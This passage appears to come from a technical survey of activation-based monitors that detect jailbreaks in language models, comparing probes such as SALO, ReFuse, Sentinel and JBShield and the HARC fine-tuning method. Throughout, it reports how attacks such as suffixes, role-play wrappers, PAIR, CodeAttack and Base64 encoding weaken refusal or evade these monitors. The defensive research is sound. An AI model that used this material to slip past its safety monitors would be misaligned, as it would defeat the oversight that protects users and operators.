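SALO takes the activations of about ten middle layers at every token and arranges them in a grid of layers by tokens. Small filters slide over the grid, each covering three adjacent layers and two, three or five adjacent tokens. SALO keeps each filter's highest value anywhere in the prompt and combines these values into one score. When Hu and colleagues used averages instead of the highest values, detection of one kind of jailbreak fell from 100% to zero.

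SALO's training set contained about 5,500 prompts labelled harmful or harmless, with known jailbreaks removed. The labels do not record whether the model refused, so SALO is a content classifier, and its success does not show that it detects refusal.

The table compares SALO with a linear probe and with GradSafe, an earlier detector based on how the model's weights would have to change to make its reply more likely to start with "Sure". Each monitor's threshold allows 10% false alarms on XSTest. The wrappers come from AutoDAN, an automated method that writes fluent jailbreak text. The last three columns give the share of attacks that each monitor flagged.

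| Model and attack | Attacks that fail without a monitor | GradSafe | Linear probe | SALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prefilling | 24.8% | 0% | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suffix | 71.2% | 17.7% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrapper | 55.6% | 10.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B, prefilling | 15.0% | 1.7% | 68.1% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B, suffix | 44.6% | 36.7% | 71.0% | 96.5% |
| Mistral-7B, wrapper | 3.2% | 2.0% | 32.0% | 98.8% |
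| Llama-3.1-8B, prefilling | 39.8% | 12.0% | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, suffix | 88.3% | 76.4% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrapper | 54.4% | 76.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

SALO's advantage over the linear probe is largest on Mistral, where it reaches 25.5 percentage points on suffixes, although the paper's text gives a margin of up to 75%. On Qwen, the two perform similarly except on suffixes. On Llama, 88.3% of the suffix attacks fail without any monitor, slightly more than the share SALO flags. The results do not separate successful attacks from failed ones, so SALO's recall on answered requests is unknown.

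GradSafe performs poorly on most of the attacks that work best. Hu and colleagues explain that these attacks make "Sure" a natural way to begin the response, which removes the signal GradSafe depends on. In this respect GradSafe resembles a reading of the model's compliance decision, since it fails when the attack has already made the model likely to comply.

The SALO study also tested a simple difference of means. Taken at the last token, it flagged none of the suffix attacks on Qwen and 0.4% of those on Llama. But it also flagged only 50% of plain harmful requests on Qwen and 13% on Llama, so the suffixes are not the only cause of the misses. Averaged over all tokens, the same kind of score flagged 32% of plain harmful requests on Llama but 100% of attacks of every type. A suffix does not make a request more harmful, so this score must be reacting to the attack text. On XSTest it ranked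 prompts no better than chance. A high detection rate on attacks alone is therefore weak evidence that a monitor detects harm. The study has no harmless requests in wrappers or with suffixes, which could show whether a monitor is reacting to the attack text instead.

### What later text can change

Hu and colleagues argue that a suffix can suppress the model's refusal but cannot erase the evidence of harm that precedes it. This is correct as far as the activations go. In "How do I make a fake invoice?", the activation at the question mark is the same with or without a suffix. A monitor that uses the highest token score can therefore never score a prompt lower because of a suffix:

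max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁, …, *s*ₘ) ≥ max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

where the first *n* tokens belong to the request and the rest to the suffix. If the request's highest score is 4, the suffix can leave the maximum at 4 or raise it.

On Llama, SALO flagged 98.3% of plain harmful requests but only 85.4% of requests with adversarial suffixes. The drop probably comes from SALO's last step, which combines the highest value of each filter using both positive and negative weights. A suffix can only raise these values, apart from small effects at the edge of the request, but strongly activating a filter with a negative weight lowers the total. This can change the monitor's verdict even though the evidence of harm is still in the activations.

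A wrapper placed before the request can affect every activation on the request's own words. SALO still flagged at least 98.8% of the AutoDAN prompts, but token order does not guarantee this, and other kinds of wrapper could weaken the harm signal on the request itself. Attackers who optimise against a particular monitor can reduce detection further. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts blocked none of 300 prompts from such an attack.

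### Unseen attack types

SALO learns from harm labels. A monitor trained on which jailbreaks succeed would instead read the model's compliance decision. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on 10,800 jailbreak attempts, created by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts. An automatic grader labelled each attempt by whether the reply fulfilled the harmful request. Because every prompt was harmful, a probe could not tell successful attempts from failed ones just by detecting harm.

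The probes used activations at the prompt's final token. With equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, their accuracy was above 80% for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. These tests used attack methods that were also in the training data. To test transfer, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods and left one out at a time. The table gives the range of mean accuracy across three kinds of probe.

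| Model | Mean accuracy in the held-out attack test |
|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 47–61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55–62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55–64% |
| Ministral-8B | 74–79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41–51% |

Transfer was poor for every model except Ministral, which had little safety training. One possible explanation is that a probe learns to recognise the attack methods themselves. Success rates vary widely between methods (for Llama-3.1-8B, the median is 4% and the maximum is 40%), so recognising the method helps to predict the outcome, but only for methods the probe was trained on. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt.

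However, the probes had learned more than the format of the attacks. When the researchers used one of the non-linear probes to push activations towards predicted attack failure, average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%, so the features that probe had learned influence whether the model complies.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery reach a different conclusion in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and found that it could also be used to weaken quite different kinds, which suggests a shared mechanism. Both results can be true, because a strong push along a shared direction may be enough to restore refusal even if differences between attacks make that direction a poor predictor of which ones will succeed. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

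New attacks keep appearing, and a probe trained on the success of known attacks may mislead an operator about the next one. SALO did better on attacks it had not trained on, but it only had to flag harmful prompts, which is easier than predicting which ones the model would answer.

### Reply positions in diffusion language models

The claim that later text cannot affect earlier activations holds only for models that process text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with the prompt followed by a fixed number of blanks, and fills in many of them at each step. The activations at each position can depend on every other position, so a suffix can change the activations on the request. But the model also has activations at the reply's positions before it has written any of it.

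Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, trained one linear classifier on the average activation over the prompt and another on the average over the blank reply positions. Both learned from the same pool of 2,048 requests labelled harmful or harmless. Their combined monitor, ReFuse, uses a weighted average:

score = λ · *p*(prompt) + (1 − λ) · *p*(reply)

where λ is between 0 and 1, and *p* is each classifier's estimate that the request is harmful. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the model LLaDA-8B. An attack succeeds only if the monitor misses it and the model then gives harmful help.

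| Attack | No monitor | Prompt classifier | Reply-position classifier | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 13.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 100.0 | 1.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| Requests nested in other tasks (ReNeLLM) | 100.0 | 23.3 | 39.4 | 14.4 |
| Blanks mixed into the prompt (DIJA) | 97.1 | 63.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Average over nine sets | 63.3 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 3.3 |

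The two classifiers have nearly the same average but fail on different attacks. DIJA was designed for diffusion models, and the classifier that reads the reply positions catches most of the DIJA attacks that the prompt classifier misses. Combining the scores therefore helps, but it also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 12.2% without a monitor to 15.6%. The benefit also depends on the model. On Dream-7B, 87.2% of the nested attacks still succeeded against ReFuse.

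To check whether the signal at the reply positions reflects the coming refusal, Hazimeh and colleagues grouped the scores at those positions by both the request and the model's response.

| Request and response | Prompts | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered | 698 | 0.000 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, refused | 22 | 0.008 | 0.26 |
| Harmful, refused | 710 | 1.000 | 0.95 |
| Harmful, answered | 1,575 | 0.998 | 0.81 |

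The score mainly tracks harm rather than the model's decision to refuse. Its median is higher for answered harmful requests than for refused harmless ones, whereas a score that tracked the decision would show the reverse. The means suggest that refusal also has some effect, though there are only 22 refused harmless requests. A tenth of the answered harmful requests scored about 0.06 or lower, so they would be hard to catch at any reasonable threshold.

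In left-to-right models, monitors at the last template token tended to follow the model's decision whether to comply. The reply-position classifier may differ because of the architecture, but its training could also explain the difference. It learned from about a thousand harm-labelled examples per class, and in tests by Mishra and colleagues, the template-token probe also followed the decision less closely as its harm-labelled training set grew.

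### Encoded requests

A measure of harm taken from a model's activations can reflect only what the model understands about the request. If someone encodes the invoice question in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and the model cannot decode it, its activations will not represent invoices or fraud. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SALO has this limit and recommend decoding such text first or adding an external filter.

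The same failure to understand requests also limits the danger. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five small models 300 harmful requests in plain text and in six altered forms. An automatic judge separated refusals and other safe replies from replies in which the model had misunderstood the request. The table shows results for four of the altered forms, some of which also added emojis or a few framing words.

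| Form of the request | Harmful help | Safe reply | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Numbers in place of letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

The models gave harmful help on 343 requests written in plain text. When the same requests were encoded in Base64, the models gave harmful help on none of them and misunderstood 299. For example, Mistral 7B replied to an encoded request about attacking a database by giving a recipe for tomato sauce. A low harm reading would do no damage in such a case, because the reply is harmless.

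The safe replies are harder to interpret because Maddula counts a short refusal as safe even if the model did not decode the request. A model that refuses encoded text because it looks suspicious could have a high decision reading and a low harm reading. The study also includes no harmless encoded requests, so it cannot show whether models treat harmful encoded text differently from encoded text in general.

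The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and more capable models can decode more. This makes encoded requests more dangerous, but it should also give an internal monitor more to detect. A text guard may be unable to decode a request that the larger model it protects understands. An internal monitor that scores only the prompt could still miss a request, because the model might not decode it until it writes its reasoning or reply.

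*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) supports the link between understanding and detection. In models fine-tuned to read ciphers, probes on the activations detected harmful requests with over 99% accuracy, even in types of cipher missing from the probes' training data. They also did better than a separate model that monitored the text. But the tests on these models included no harmless messages in cipher, so the probes may partly have recognised the ciphers themselves.

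### Ordinary typing errors

A model usually interprets a request correctly despite typos, but a probe can still misclassify it. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a single typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a typo in the middle of a message barely affects a probe that reads the end, while one in the last word can affect it strongly.

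In one study, researchers trained several probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, from harmless ones. They then added about three small errors to each prompt, mostly near the end. For a linear probe at the end of the user's turn, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The table gives the change in recall for different probes, including under a harsher test with a typo in every second word.

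| Probe | A few errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one position | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network, average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest values over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Probing several positions almost removes the damage from errors near the end. When typos are everywhere, a plain average includes all the disturbed activations, while attention and maximum probes can draw mainly on the tokens that still carry a clear signal. A larger probe at a single position did no better than the linear one, so position matters more than the probe's capacity.

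Single-position probes also have a remedy. David and colleagues add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, take the reading at its end, and then restore the model's earlier state so that the added text does not affect the reply. The effect of the typos has mostly faded by the end of the added text. A probe retrained for this position lost only 0.6 points of recall to the same errors, falling from 99.3% to 98.7%. Training the original probe on misspelled prompts instead left a loss of 3.7 points.

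Typos can also affect the decision. A language-model judge compared three models' replies to clean and misspelled prompts, and found that the intended meaning survived in 94.6% of 594 pairs. But in 27 of the 294 harmful pairs, the model switched between refusing and complying. Fifteen of these switches were towards compliance, mostly when every second word had a typo. Heavy misspelling can therefore weaken refusal even when the model still understands the request. A monitor can still detect a misspelled request. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, Latent Guard flagged the Tokyo earthquake request, which was full of misspellings.

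Unfamiliar data reduced recall much more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested the linear probe on datasets it wasn't trained on, its recall on correctly typed prompts was 38.9% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The added text raised recall to 47.2%.

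## Using the gap between recognised harm and refusal as an alarm

Zhao and colleagues reported that some jailbreaks weaken refusal but leave the model's judgment of harm in place. A monitor could look for this state directly. It is called a recognition-refusal gap: the harm reading is high but the decision reading is low. In its simplest form, the rule flags a request *x* when

harm(*x*) > *t*(harm) and refusal(*x*) < *t*(refusal)

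The operator uses harmless traffic to set both thresholds, for example placing each at the value that 1% of harmless requests exceed. A decision reading below its threshold then means that the model's inclination to refuse is within the normal range for harmless requests.

### The rule applied to four requests

The readings below are invented. They are in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests, and both thresholds are 2.1.

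| Request | Harm reading | Decision reading | Model's response | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "How do I make a fake invoice?" | 3.6 | 4.5 | Refuses | No |
| Role-play with a crooked bookkeeper | 3.0 | 0.4 | Answers | **Yes** |
| Soft paraphrase: "For a novel, how might a bookkeeper bill a client for work nobody did?" | 1.2 | 0.3 | Answers | No |
| Harmless but refused: "How can I spot a fake invoice?" | 2.4 | 2.8 | Refuses | No |

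The rule does not flag the plain request, because the model refuses it anyway. It flags the role-play request, which a decision reading alone could not distinguish from ordinary questions with equally low scores. It does not flag the harmless question, which a harm reading alone would have flagged, but the model still refuses that question needlessly. The rule misses the soft paraphrase, whose harm reading is too low.

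The second condition can only remove flags, so at a given harm threshold the rule never catches an answered request that the harm reading alone would miss. Any advantage has to come from fewer false alarms. Suppose the harm reading flags 100 of 10,000 harmless requests, and 40 of those also have a decision reading above the refusal threshold. The rule flags only the other 60, so the operator can lower the harm threshold until it flags 100 harmless requests again, and may catch a few more harmful ones. But if only 1% of harmless requests exceed the refusal threshold, the second condition can remove false alarms on at most that 1%.

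The rule also needs a harm reading that stays high when refusal drops. Mishra and colleagues found that the activation monitors with the highest detection rates largely follow the model's decision whether to comply, so their readings would tend to drop too.

No published study seems to have tested this rule, or a score based on the difference between the two readings, at a fixed false-alarm rate. SafeSwitch comes closest. It combines a harm score with a prediction of compliance, but its cut-off is fixed in advance instead of set using harmless traffic. The argument for the rule relies mostly on studies of how jailbreaks affect the two signals.

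### Role-play that leaves the harm signal in place

The most detailed evidence for a gap comes from *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026). For each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, they wrote a harmless counterpart that kept the topic, grammatical form and requested output but dropped the harmful goal. They then placed both versions in four wrappers: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a simulated attack exercise and a historical case study. Four open models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and collection, but at most 10.4% of the wrapped harmful requests, averaged over the wrappers.

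To see what the wrappers changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for their harmless counterparts. Let *r* be this difference for plain requests and *d* the same difference for wrapped ones. The share of the original contrast that survives the wrapper is

share = (*d* · *r*) / |*r*|²

This share is called harmfulness retention when measured at the request's tokens, and refusal transfer when measured at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. A value of 1 means the contrast along *r* is as strong as it was without the wrapper, and 0 means no contrast remains along *r*.

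Suppose *r* is (3, 4) at both the request and the start of the reply, so |*r*|² is 25. If *d* is (4, 2) at the request, retention is (12 + 8) / 25 = 0.8. If *d* is (1.5, −0.5) at the start of the reply, transfer is (4.5 − 2) / 25 = 0.1. The measured values are close to these. The table gives them for the last quarter of the layers, with AdvBench first and HarmBench second. "Refusal lost" covers requests that the model refused in plain form but not in the wrapper.

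| Model | Retention, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.14, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.11, 0.17 | 0.26, 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.30, 0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76, 0.88 | 0.07, 0.09 | None kept |

When a wrapper defeats refusal, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests mostly survives at the request but mostly disappears at the start of the reply. Most of this loss is a reduction in length. For Llama on AdvBench, the contrast kept 99% of its length at the request but only 29% at the start of the reply. Transfer was higher when the model still refused, even when Chowdhury and colleagues measured both groups against the same reference direction.

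Part of the retention follows from the architecture, because instructions placed after a request cannot change the activations on the request's own words. For Llama and the Qwen models, the wrapped prompts also lacked a short system message that the plain prompts had. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing message is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

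A bigger problem for an alarm is that retention is calculated from the averages of two groups, while a monitor has to classify a single request without a harmless counterpart for comparison. Suppose plain harmful requests have an average harm reading of 4, their harmless counterparts average 0, and the alarm flags readings above 2.1. If a wrapper changes the averages to 1.5 and −1.7, the difference is still 3.2, or 80% of the original, but the average harmful request is no longer flagged. If the wrapper changes them to 5.7 and 2.5, retention is again 80%, but the average harmless request is now flagged. An alarm can therefore miss many harmful requests or raise many false alarms even when retention is high.

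Transfer is also low when the model refuses. In the three models that kept some refusals, the contrast at the start of the reply was 26% to 40% of its normal strength. A rule that treats a weak refusal signal as compliance could flag many wrapped requests that the model was going to refuse. Those flags would do little harm, but they would make the alarm unreliable for identifying which attacks had succeeded.

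### Restoring refusal by editing the activations

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the weakened contrast affects the model's response. They left the prompt unchanged and added the missing part, *r* − *d*, to one layer's activations at the start of the reply. With the best layer and strength for each wrapper, Llama refused every wrapped request it had not refused before. Gemma refused 76% to 100% of such requests, and Qwen2.5 refused 71% to 100%. Results for Qwen3 ranged from almost no effect in the military wrapper to complete refusal in the historical one. Removing the plain contrast had the opposite effect, and Qwen2.5 stopped refusing up to 96.8% of plain harmful requests.

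These figures are optimistic because the same requests were used to find the directions and to test them. A second experiment used separate requests for the two steps, although most of the test requests had appeared in earlier analyses. It divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. On average over three models, harmful compliance was 13.9% without a wrapper, at most 26.4% with any one part, and 80.2% with all three. The researchers then gave the models prompts with the scenario and closing instructions, but shifted the activations towards their average for prompts without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 54.5 percentage points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3.

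The same edit raised refusal of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The activations at the start of the reply clearly influence refusal, but editing them this way makes a model refuse more in general. The experiment does not show that the edit makes refusal depend again on a judgment of harm that the model had kept.

### Sentinel's layer-wise probes

Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, describe a similar mismatch, which they call a recognition–enforcement gap. They trained a small neural-network probe on the last token's activation at each layer. Wrappers that change the meaning of the context reduced the model's refusals by 41%, while the performance of middle-layer probes dropped by only 6%.

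In Qwen3-4B, probes in the early layers usually detected harmful prompts that opened with a claim to be fictional, but probes in the last layers mostly missed them. An operator who relied on a late layer could conclude that the model had not recognised the harm. Liu and colleagues therefore built a detector, Sentinel, that combines the activations of five to eight layers chosen because their errors differ.

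Sentinel is a content classifier trained on harm labels. It has no separate reading of the model's decision to comply or refuse, so it does not measure the gap between recognised harm and refusal. Its training data also limit what "recognition" can mean here, because the 1,000 harmful examples were descriptions based on sexually explicit images and the 1,000 harmless ones were descriptions of scenes at home. A probe could separate these by detecting sexual content, which would still be present if a wrapper were added.

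Liu and colleagues say that Sentinel halves the number of harmful prompts missed by the protected model's own refusal. Their main comparison uses accuracy and AUROC. On Llama-3.1-8B, Sentinel's average accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 81.5% when they asked the model itself to judge the prompts and 58.3% for Llama Guard 3. On the one collection that mixed tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, Sentinel's lead over the model's judgment was only 1.6 points. Each method used its own threshold, rather than one set to give equal false-alarm rates, so some of Sentinel's advantage over the model could come from flagging more prompts.

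*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also reports that middle layers respond to harmful content when a jailbreak succeeds. Its detector averages the strongest signals from individual attention heads and uses the threshold that gives the best F1. But it obtains those signals by projecting onto a refusal direction, so it is unclear whether they reflect recognised harm or a tendency to refuse that later layers override.

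### Jailbreaks that lower the harm reading

If jailbreaks usually reduced how much harm the model recognised, there would often be no gap to detect. Ball and colleagues found signs of this in several older chat models. They built a harm direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites with similar wording, then measured how closely the activations at the end of each instruction matched it. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks made the match considerably weaker.

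Steering experiments gave further evidence. In Vicuna 13B, subtracting one jailbreak's direction from the activations cut the success rate of previously successful attacks to an average of 2.3%. When the researchers first removed the harm component from the jailbreak direction, 48.0% of the attacks still succeeded, not far below the 66.2% for a random direction. Much of the jailbreak direction's effect in Vicuna 13B therefore involves harm, but removing the harm component made little difference in MPT 7B.

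How much a method lowered the harm reading did not predict whether it worked. Asking for a poem lowered the reading more than almost any other method, but worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. Asking Qwen1.5 14B to play an "evil confidant" lowered it much less and worked about 96% of the time. In cases like the second, the model may recognise much of the harm and comply anyway, which is the combination required for the gap rule to raise an alarm.

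The harm direction may also partly encode refusal. Ball and colleagues checked the direction by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, but a pure refusal direction would have the same effect. They knew that activations at the end of an instruction can encode the decision whether to refuse, so they repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over all the tokens. The drops in recognised harm were then smaller in every model except MPT 7B, so some of the apparent loss of recognition was probably a loss of refusal.

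*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compares successful and failed attacks. Among harmful prompts in wrappers, an internal harm score had an AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success, so a successful attack scored higher than a failed one in only 22% of pairs. Successful attacks, which a monitor most needs to catch, therefore tended to have lower harm scores, though some may still have been above a usable threshold.

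Rewording a request can lower the harm reading without any obvious jailbreak. In Karne's tests, only 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered had a harm reading above the threshold, so the gap rule could catch at most 24% of them. The refusal reading was above its own threshold on 27%, and if these included every request with a high harm reading, the rule would catch none.

Lowering the harm threshold from 2.1 to 1.2, the average for these requests, would cause many false alarms. If the readings of harmless requests followed a normal distribution, about 12% would exceed the new threshold. The second condition would lower that rate by at most one percentage point, because only 1% of harmless requests exceed the refusal threshold.

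### DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack

*HARC* shows that different attacks can change the two signals differently. It measures three kinds of successful jailbreak along separate harm and refusal directions. DAN, short for "do anything now", gives the model a persona without restrictions. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until it works, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The table also includes what the gap rule would probably do, which is an inference because the study did not test such a rule or set thresholds for one.

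| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B: harm and refusal readings | Flag? | Qwen2.5-7B: harm and refusal readings | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Harm high, refusal low | **Yes** | Both moderate to high | Probably not |
| PAIR | Harm below that of harmless prompts, refusal high | No | Both moderate to high | Probably not |
| CodeAttack | Both low | No | Both low | No |

Only DAN on Llama clearly produces the gap. CodeAttack looks like a harmless request on both readings, so no thresholds would separate it from ordinary traffic. For DAN and PAIR on Qwen, the harm reading alone might work better than the gap rule, because also requiring a low refusal reading would cancel flags on successful attacks.

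PAIR on Llama reverses the gap. The harm reading is very low and the refusal reading is high, yet the model answers. *HARC* suggests that the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions, which would explain the low harm reading. The high refusal reading is harder to explain. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless prompts, so on rewritten prompts it may measure something other than the model's inclination to refuse.

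The harm direction may partly measure punctuation. It comes from comparing AdvBench prompts with ordinary conversations at the last instruction token, where Llorente-Saguer found that punctuation alone can separate AdvBench from ordinary instructions. PAIR and CodeAttack change how a prompt ends, which could lower the harm reading even if the model's judgment of harm stayed the same.

### Readings taken during the reply

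The harm signal often returns once the model starts to answer. *HARC* builds two more directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of sample replies. The reply harm direction is the difference between harmful and harmless replies, and the reply refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful replies to the same kind of request.

On both models, replies to DAN and PAIR prompts had high harm readings, close to those of other harmful replies. Replies to CodeAttack prompts had readings between those of ordinary and other harmful replies. A monitor that checks replies therefore has a good chance of catching DAN and PAIR and some chance of catching CodeAttack, even when the request showed no sign of harm.

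The gap rule would not benefit in the same way. During replies to DAN and PAIR, the refusal reading was also high, even though the model was already complying. *HARC* describes this as a refusal signal that comes too late to change the reply. A rule that required a low refusal reading would miss these replies, so an operator should use the harm reading alone during the reply. The operator no longer needs to predict compliance at that point, because the text shows whether the model is answering.

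Waiting also forces the system either to hold back the first part of every reply or to risk showing harmful text before it can intervene. The published readings are also somewhat favourable, because they come from the token at which each type of prompt gave its strongest signal. In use, the type of attack isn't known in advance, so a monitor would have to check for a high value anywhere in the reply, which gives harmless replies more chances to trigger a false alarm.

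### JBShield's two-concept rule

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested a similar two-condition rule, but its second condition requires a sign of jailbreaking instead of a lack of refusal. They describe a "toxic concept", which harmful prompts activate, and a "jailbreak concept", which jailbreaks add, making the model more willing to comply.

JBShield represents each concept as a direction. To find the toxic direction, it pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracts their activations, and takes the single direction that captures most of these differences. The jailbreak direction comes from pairs of jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. For a new prompt, JBShield computes two scores, each at the layer that best separates the relevant groups:

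toxic score = cos(*h* − average harmless activation, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(*h* − average harmful activation, jailbreak direction)

Here *h* is the activation of the prompt's last token at the given layer. JBShield flags the prompt if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should have a high toxic score but a low jailbreak score, so JBShield does not flag it, and neither does the gap rule. A wrapped request that the model still refuses could trigger JBShield but not the gap rule, because only the gap rule checks whether refusal has weakened.

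To support their interpretation of the two directions, Zhang and colleagues listed the words closest to each. In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction for plain harmful prompts was close to "caution" and "warning", and the jailbreak direction for several attacks was close to "sure" and "yes". They concluded that models recognise the harm in jailbreaks. The evidence is weaker for encoded requests. When they computed the toxic direction from Base64 prompts, the closest words included "decode" and "base", which suggests that the direction partly represented the encoding.

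Calibrated on 30 examples of each type, JBShield detected nine kinds of jailbreak on five models with an average F1 of 0.94. It did worse on PAIR in Mistral, with 84% accuracy using 30 examples and 55% using 10. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so the tests did not measure how often JBShield would flag harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 71.8% for JBShield and 91.2% for Sentinel.

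JBShield sets its thresholds to maximise Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. This gives false alarms too little weight for most operators. A threshold with 95% recall and 10% false alarms scores 0.85, and one with 80% recall and 1% false alarms scores 0.79, so JBShield would choose the first. It sets the toxic threshold using harmful and harmless examples, and the jailbreak threshold using jailbreaks and harmful examples, so neither step controls how much ordinary traffic the full rule will flag.

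Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that the rule does not hold up against attackers who adapt their prompts to it.

### Training harm and refusal to move together

Instead of raising an alarm when the model recognises harm without refusing, a developer can try to train that state away. This is the purpose of the fine-tuning method in *HARC*, whose name stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. For each prompt, it measures the cosine similarity of the activations to the harm direction at the last instruction token, *p*(harm), and to the refusal direction after the request, *p*(refusal). Training then minimises

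harmful prompt: max(0, *m* − *p*(harm)) + max(0, *m* − *p*(refusal))

harmless prompt: max(0, *p*(harm)) + max(0, *p*(refusal))

where *m* is the level that both signals should reach on harmful prompts. Suppose *m* is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a harm value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1. The harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training pushes only the refusal signal up. The formula never compares the two signals with each other. They become linked because training raises both on harmful prompts and lowers both on harmless ones.

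The method applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so it can act on attacks that hide the harm in the request. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Average attack success covers PAIR, CodeAttack, persuasion and nested fictional scenes.

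| Model and training | Average attack success | CodeAttack success | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

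HARC made the models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples also reduced successful attacks but made over-refusal much worse, so the improvement on harmless prompts depends on HARC's extra penalties. The HARC-trained models scored about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

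An attacker who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples. The study did not test attacks designed specifically to defeat the method. CodeAttack still succeeded about a third of the time, because its prompts barely activate either direction and so give the training little signal to strengthen.

This training would also leave the gap rule with fewer attacks to flag. After training, DAN and PAIR prompts moved towards the plain harmful prompts, with both readings high, while CodeAttack prompts stayed among the harmless ones, with both readings low.
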